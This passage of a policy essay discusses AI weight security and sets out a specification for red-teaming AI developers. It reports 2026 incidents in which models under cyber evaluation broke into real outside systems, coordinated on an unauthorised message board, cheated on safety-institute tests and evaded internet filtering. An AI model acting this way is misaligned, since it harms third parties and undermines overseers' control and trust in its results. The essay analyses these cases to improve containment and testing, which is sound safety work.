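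Criminals can also download models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's finding that the best open-weight models had reached the level leading closed models were at four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. So if a system withstands the best restricted model today, gangs that depend on open-weight models might have an equally capable one in only four months. AISI cautions that the finding can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A gang that steals access to the restricted model wouldn't have to wait for an open-weight equivalent.

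Banks have the most developed schemes for this kind of testing. According to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025), the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires large banks to undergo realistic attack tests at least every three years. The European Central Bank uses the TIBER-EU framework for these tests. The red team must spend at least 12 weeks attacking live systems, according to DORA TLPT's *DORA Article 26. Threat-Led Penetration Testing, in full*. The 12-week minimum is a good precedent for AI developers, but three years between tests is far too long given how fast attackers' tools improve.

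Britain's scheme, CBEST, also tests live systems. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 tests in which testers used 469 tactics successfully. They most often imitated capable state groups, organised criminals and malicious insiders. The Bank lists "AI-driven automation" among the techniques of highly capable attackers, but the report adds no new regulatory expectations, so it doesn't oblige testers to use AI agents.

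An SL3 test also has to cover tier compression, which testers will miss if they associate AI mainly with the most capable attackers. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), from the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, recommends planning red-team exercises around less skilled attackers who now perform above their expected level.

Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026) reports that the ECB asked large banks to assess the changing threat and submit action plans by 31 October 2026.

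### Getting hold of the tools

Testers may be unable to get the best attack tools legally. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only through Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for defensive work, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The public version, Fable 5, has safety filters that Mythos 5 lacks. Mishcon de Reya found in its own testing that these filters block routine security work that would not help an attacker.

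The filters can also distort a test without anyone noticing, because they pass the cybersecurity requests they detect to a less capable model. A red team could therefore report that it used Fable when a weaker model answered many of its requests, so its logs should record which model answered each one.

ActuIA's *AI & Banks* points out that DORA requires banks to run red-team tests but gives them no right to use restricted attack models. A bank that hasn't been invited to use these models may have to test its defences with weaker tools than an attacker could get by stealing one.

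Developers nevertheless have good reason to limit access, because each approved tester gives attackers another party to steal it from. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* (2026) attributes one case of unauthorised access to a chain of breaches at outside suppliers. Trusted-access programmes should give red teams keys that expire after the test, work only from the test network and have a spending limit.

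The best model for attacking an AI developer may belong to a competitor. Anthropic keeps Fable requests for 30 days to detect misuse, so if OpenAI's red team used Fable, Anthropic would hold a record of OpenAI's weaknesses. OpenAI could use its own strongest model and an open-weight model on its own machines, and ask a government body such as AISI to run Fable under an agreement about who sees the results.

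### Keeping the agents within bounds

In July and August 2026, three organisations disclosed that models had acted against real outside systems during cybersecurity tests (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026; Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026; AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026).

| Tester | What happened | What contributed | Rule for a red team |
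|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Models broke into its research systems and Hugging Face | Tasks with no known solution; monitors that OpenAI used elsewhere were not running | Let agents stop without a solution; monitor every run |
| Anthropic | In six of 141,006 runs, models broke into three organisations' systems | An internet connection that neither Anthropic nor its partner Irregular knew was open; no limits on where to search | Check every connection before starting; list the permitted targets |
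| AISI | In 10 of 122 runs, models took 19 unauthorised actions | Deliberate internet access; no monitoring designed to watch the test live | Block the internet by default; stop forbidden actions automatically |

After these incidents, Anthropic asked outside testers who use its pre-release models with reduced safeguards to run tests in an isolated environment whose only outside connection is to the model. Before the real runs, testers should have the model try to escape that environment, under close supervision and without internet access. Anthropic also asked them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". It had wrongly told its own models that they had no internet access, and the models mistook real systems for part of the exercise.

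Anthropic also asks testers to confirm that every task is solvable, because agents given an impossible task are more likely to act outside their permitted limits. The test at OpenAI had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board.

That practice is awkward for a red team, because breaking into a well-defended system is supposed to be impossible. One answer is to plant some flaws in the copy under attack and to accept "no further route found" as a successful result. The planted flaws give the agents something to find and show how good the team is at finding flaws. If a team finds only four of ten, its failure to reach the weights is weak evidence that they are secure.

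A red team can turn off a model's refusals to write attack code and keep the instructions that restrict agents to their targets, after checking that these instructions don't also weaken permitted attacks. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and standing instructions used in ChatGPT.

Somebody must also have the authority to stop the test. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent can do a lot in 30 minutes, so software should block the activity first and let people decide whether to resume it.

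Testers need complete logs to keep the test safe and to judge its result. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions, so a tester can't count on outsiders to report a mistake. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models broke the rules of AISI's tests in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, so when an agent claims to have reached the weights, a person should check that it defeated the protections rather than exploited a quirk of the test.

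These rules suit a sealed copy of a network better than the live network, which has to stay connected. A red team can run its agents at full strength on the copy, then have people try the routes that worked on the live system and approve each action, as in AISI's third method.

### A specification for an SL3 claim

The specification below uses the budgets from the model clause for OC3 and the 12 weeks from the European rules for banks. The numbers of agents and planted flaws are placeholders.

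| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Target | A sealed copy of the systems that protect the weights, with dummy weights and the usual alarms, then the live systems |
| Team | Outside specialists whom the auditor approves, with the design, the code and any other access they need |
| Models | The developer's strongest model, the strongest available from another company and the strongest open-weight model, all without refusals of attack work |
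| Computing | $1 million for the outside group and $10,000 for the insider, at public prices, plus the AI tools the insider has at work |
| Agents | At least 50 at once, able to share findings through a monitored channel |
| Time | 12 weeks of active attacks |
| Starting points | No access; the widest access any one employee has; a supplier's technician's access |
| Layers | Attack each layer on the copy as if the other had already failed |
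| Work for people only | Entering buildings and trying to deceive staff, within agreed limits |
| Defenders | The normal security staff, who don't know the dates |
| Planted flaws | Ten on the copy, unknown to the team |
| Safe conduct | Written targets, no internet access for agents, automatic blocking, and a named person who can stop the test |
| Records | Model versions, agent software, spending, full transcripts and network traffic |
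| Pass | The team finds at least eight planted flaws, but without using them cannot remove the dummy weights or defeat either layer |
| Expiry | After six months, or 60 days after a more capable attack tool becomes available, unless the developer repeats the test |

The agents need to share findings because testing them separately can underestimate what they can do as a group. In OpenAI's incident, agents that pooled their work achieved far more than any one might have alone. Ten planted flaws are too few to measure a team's skill precisely, and they may be easier to find than real ones, but the test will still reveal a badly equipped team.

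A company will probably publish only a short summary of its test. An invented example shows what to look for:

> A leading security firm spent three weeks testing our systems with state-of-the-art AI. It found 14 issues, all of which we have fixed, and did not gain access to model weights.

| Wording | Possible weakness |
|---|---|
| "Three weeks" | Far less time than an OC3 group has, and perhaps only a few hundred dollars of computing |
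| "Our systems" | The test may have covered the public website and not the interface to the weights |
| "State-of-the-art AI" | An outdated model, a single agent, or a model whose filters passed the work to a weaker one |
| "All of which we have fixed" | Nobody may have attacked the fixes |
| "Did not gain access" | The team may have started only from outside, with no insider scenario, or the security staff may have known it was coming |

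The Bank of England advises firms to assess whether their fixes work. For an AI developer, this should mean letting the same agents attack again after the fixes are made. A company could hire three red teams and publish only the best result. To prevent this, it should register each test with its auditor before the test begins, and the auditor should publish the number of tests registered, passed and abandoned.

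## Deciding what to do while defences lag behind attackers

If a red team reaches the dummy weights, the developer knows that it needs stronger protections, but those may take a year or more to build. Until they are finished, the developer won't meet the higher required level of protection, and it has to decide how to operate with its models still on its servers.

Gaps tend to open because attackers can change their tools much faster than defenders can change their facilities. A gang can connect its agents to a new model and retry last month's failed attacks within days. A developer moving from SL3 to SL4 has to order hardware, rebuild servers and vet staff, and some parts of SL5 take years.

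A gap closes when the developer finishes the protections. It can also close because defenders fix the flaws that made attacks easy, or because an equally capable model becomes public and the weights are no longer worth stealing. The developer can't count on either, so while it builds the protections, it should try to make a theft less likely or less harmful.

The longer the gap lasts, the more likely a theft becomes. The table shows the risk over the nine-month and 25-month gaps from the SL4 estimate, using the earlier formula for repeated attempts and counting each month as one independent attempt. The monthly risks are invented.

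| Chance of theft per month | 9-month gap | 25-month gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3%, with no interim measures | 24% | 53% |
| 1.5%, with interim measures | 13% | 31% |

Interim measures that halve the monthly risk are worth having, but they are a poor reason to build defences more slowly. A company that relies on them for 25 months is more likely to lose its weights than one that does nothing extra for nine months.

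### Cutting exposure at once

The quickest measures are to delete spare copies of the weights, remove people's access and slow outgoing network links. OpenAI did some of this in the summer of 2026, after its models broke into Hugging Face. It reduced standing privileges, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and isolated its riskier workloads so that one compromised service would not by itself open a route to the internet. OpenAI made these changes to contain its own models, but they would also hinder anyone trying to steal the weights.

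OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then reviewed the workloads one by one before letting them resume. A significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold on 18 August. The company estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the work it monitored.

A company in a hurry can also pick the wrong measures. Karnofsky (2026), who led Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, writes in a personal account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the company focused on a few measures to reach ASL-3, especially limits on outgoing bandwidth. Karnofsky considers those limits a fairly good bet but worries that Anthropic neglected many small, "unsexy" improvements that would have helped against a wider range of threats. A developer whose defences lag behind attackers should therefore start with whichever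 route to the weights its red team found easiest.

Cutting the number of copies also has a limit, because a model with many customers has to run in many places. A company can confine an unreleased model to one site much more easily.

### Delaying training or release

Delaying a model's release only partly protects its weights. It keeps copies out of the data centres that would serve customers, but a thief can still take the weights from the research servers. Delaying training is more effective, since nobody can steal a model that doesn't exist, but it doesn't protect the models the company already has.

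Companies did pause in 2026. OpenAI's best-known pause, from 20 September to 1 October, came after an agent reached the live internet and was not about theft of weights. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) explains that the agent was supposed to search a stored copy of the web during a training run, but it found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's safety case, its written argument that the run was safe, had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet. The company stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the fix and run its own attacks on the system again. It resumed after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

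The episode is still a useful precedent for weight security, because OpenAI treated the failure of a stated assumption as a reason to stop and set a condition for restarting. A developer could do the same when a gang becomes able to defeat a layer that the developer's safety case relies on. The developer's pause might have to be longer, since eleven days would cover about 4% of a nine-month gap. OpenAI had to repair and test a network control, whereas a company short of SL4 might have to wait for new servers.

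A long pause by one company puts it at a disadvantage because its competitors continue. Even a pause required by law may be only partial. In the earlier essay *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky worried about a ban on large training runs that left companies free to improve their algorithms and accumulate hardware. They would presumably advance quickly once the ban ended.

### Releasing to defenders first

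A developer can also try to slow the attackers. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview first to selected organisations, which gave them time to find and fix flaws before criminals had a similar tool. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI now release some models to selected partners first.

When a company holds back its model, other developers benefit too, because a gang could have used the model against any of them. But the head start has to be long enough for defenders to find flaws, write fixes and install them. RAND's SL2 allows 21 days for updates to production systems, so a fix written in the last three weeks of the head start may still not be installed when attackers get the model.

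The evidence from Mythos Preview is mixed. The selected organisations found more serious flaws, though perhaps only because they searched more. Contractors also got unauthorised access to the model the same month. A head start also ends early if a competitor releases a similar model to everyone.

Restricting a model also makes its weights more attractive to thieves, because stealing them then provides abilities that almost nobody can buy, as well as a way to remove the safeguards. If anyone can pay to use the model, a thief gains mainly the removal of the safeguards. A developer that stages a release because its own security is behind therefore reduces one danger but increases the risk of theft, so it should tighten access to the weights at the same time.

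### Asking for help, or going ahead in public

RAND expects SL5 to need help from the national security community. Companies are poorly placed to defend themselves against foreign states alone, and unlike nuclear operators, they have no government agency that routinely does this for them. During a short gap, the most useful help would be what a government can supply quickly, such as intelligence about who is attacking and vetting for key staff, because secure data centres would take too long.

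Governments could also impose rules on competitors, so that each company would lose less by pausing. GovAI argues that if competition is the main obstacle, as Anthropic believes, the company should press harder for regulation. OpenAI has since made a related proposal, under which developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of shared thresholds (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026, an AI-assisted summary of a company post). The post does not specify where the first threshold would be or how a company would pass it.

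A government could misuse the power to block a model's release. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi accepts this as a fair objection, since a veto would give officials enormous leverage over a company.

The remaining choice is to proceed and publish the shortfall in defences. Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic promises Risk Reports every three to six months that address any gap between its own measures and those it recommends for the industry. Karnofsky argues that a company finds it easier to be honest about a gap when admitting it doesn't force the company to stop. Publication also lets customers and legislators respond.

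Disclosing a security gap reduces the risk only if somebody responds. GovAI expects that a report admitting unacceptable risk while defending a release would prompt a much weaker reaction than a pause would. A detailed account of missing protections would help attackers, so a company should publish the length of the gap and the class of attacker it can't stop, and give the technical details only to its auditor.

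### Anthropic's change of policy

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to delay models it couldn't protect. From its second version, the old policy had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was passing, or about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. GovAI explains that the rewrite reversed the default. Anthropic used to start from strong protection and could weaken it if others didn't match it, but now it starts from a lower level and commits to more if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

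The company gave three reasons: its tests could not establish whether a model had passed a threshold, governments had done little, and no company could easily meet the higher requirements alone. Karnofsky adds that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed attackers in that time without pausing, perhaps for years, or accepting restrictions with a similar effect.

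A pause might have been worthwhile if it had persuaded others to act, but Karnofsky thought it more likely to look like a false alarm. More than nine months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic lacked a good argument that the risk from its models was low, but it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

Anthropic also cited RAND's 2024 judgement that SL5 was "currently not possible". That judgement supports dropping a promise to reach SL5. But Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 for models that could help develop new biological or chemical weapons, and RAND did not call SL4 impossible. The case against promising SL4 therefore depends on Karnofsky's estimate of how long it would take to reach, which outsiders can't check.

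The critics' main reply is that a requirement that can be dropped when it becomes hard to meet was never a requirement. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic wrote that a company hasn't committed to pausing "if you can simply change the commitment any time". The same critic recalled Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company in advance. Another argued that people had relied on the promise when they chose their careers.

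thezvi makes a more practical criticism. Version 3.0 has no check that a model must pass before release, and Anthropic no longer has to maintain the ability to pause, so it might be unprepared if it ever wanted to. The policy's commitments leave out what thezvi considers the most likely situation, in which Anthropic has a close competitor with worse safeguards.

Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic gave the impression that it had bound itself, but denies that the company can change its policy at will. The rewrite took a year of effort, and he would like future changes to take somewhat less, but still some. He also thinks the old rule was doing harm, because staff felt enormous pressure to conclude that models were below the threshold for a pause, and work on the next level had lost urgency because nobody could see how to reach it. But he believes that the old policy's demand for strong defences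 against jailbreaks, which was difficult but achievable, made the company do work it would not otherwise have done.

This is good evidence that impossible targets can distort a company's judgement, especially as it comes from someone who helped design them, but it doesn't show that the company should be free to choose its own response. If staff can't assess a model honestly because the answer could place a heavy burden on the company, using an outside assessor addresses the problem more directly than removing the burden.

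Later events partly contradict Karnofsky's prediction that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. In August, OpenAI paused part of its work on Astra, as its Preparedness Framework required. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

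Anthropic had argued in mid-August that it did not need to pause if it followed its safeguards. Yet Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the company paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, one involving Mythos 5. One company therefore paused under a rule, and the other paused after dropping its rule. Both pauses were short, so they provide little evidence about whether any company would stop for the year or more that reaching SL4 might take.

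Tier compression makes Anthropic's position harder to defend. The company gave up its promise because stopping states seemed out of reach. But if some criminals acquire a state's hacking skill, a company that can't stop states can't stop those criminals either, and there are far more criminals than states.

A policy can avoid both an impossible promise and an empty one if it keeps the required level fixed during a gap and prescribes what the developer must do until it reaches that level:

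> If the developer lacks a protection that this policy requires, it must tell its board and auditor within 7 days. Within 30 days, it must delete every copy of the weights that it does not need, suspend all access that staff are not using, and publish how long it expects the gap to last. Until the gap closes, it must not start training a model that needs even stronger protection, unless the board approves and publishes its reasons. The developer may not use its failure to meet the required level as a reason to lower it.

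The company can meet every duty here, so it has less reason to abandon the clause when it applies. However, the board can still approve the next model, and the company could delete the clause. Requiring 90 days' notice before any weakening, as proposed earlier for the annex, would at least prevent the company from deleting it on the day of the decision.

### When security costs more than it protects

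Closing a gap by imposing every possible strict measure would slow safety research as well as other innovation, though some developers will be tempted to do it. Google DeepMind's framework already cites harm to innovation as a reason for lower security. When OpenAI moved its work into more secure systems, the new rules also delayed safety and alignment projects, so it had to give them priority. If stricter access took a tenth of the working time of 200 safety researchers for nine months (invented figures), a developer would lose 15 person-years of their work.

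Karnofsky also says that staff who find a rule unreasonable try to satisfy its wording instead of its purpose, and that resentment of the rule can turn people against safety measures in general. A researcher who can't get work done through the approved interface might keep an unofficial copy of the weights, which is what a thief would look for.

These are good reasons to reject measures aimed at attackers who have little interest in a model, and to ask the people who must follow a rule whether they can, but weaker reasons to leave a known gap open. Deleting forgotten copies and unused accounts places almost no burden on researchers, and the company can relax a bandwidth limit if it proves too strict.

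### Choosing by the gap and the harm

The decision depends mainly on how long the gap will last and how much harm a stolen model could do. The estimate of harm should account for further training after the theft, which *We're Not Ready* points out could make the model more dangerous.

The choice also depends on which steps the company can reverse. If it cuts an employee's access, it can restore that access later. But deleting a model from a badly protected data centre does not remove a copy already stolen from there, and withdrawing a model does not remove the attack tools that gangs have built with it. A pause in training is only partly reversible, because the company may never regain its lead, so the table reserves it for long gaps and severe harm. "Limited" harm means public models can already do most of what the stolen one could. "Severe" means the model could help to cause mass deaths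 or automate AI research. The table's boundaries in months are judgements.

| Gap | Harm from theft | Reversible steps to take now | Irreversible risks to avoid until the gap closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | Limited | Delete spare copies; suspend unused access | None beyond normal practice |
| Under 3 months | Severe | The same, and slow the outgoing links | Placing copies in new data centres |
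| 3 to 12 months | Limited | Delete spare copies; suspend unused access; publish the length of the gap | Placing copies at less secure sites |
| 3 to 12 months | Severe | All of the above; run the model at as few sites as possible; ask the government for intelligence and vetting | General release of a model that strengthens attackers |
| Over 12 months | Limited | As for 3 to 12 months with limited harm, and retire the model early if a safer one can replace it | Placing copies at any new site |
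| Over 12 months | Severe | All of the above; pause training of stronger models; take weights offline where no essential service needs them | Creating or releasing any model that needs the missing protection |

If the estimated gap spans two rows, the developer should start with the reversible steps for the longer gap and relax them if the protections arrive early.
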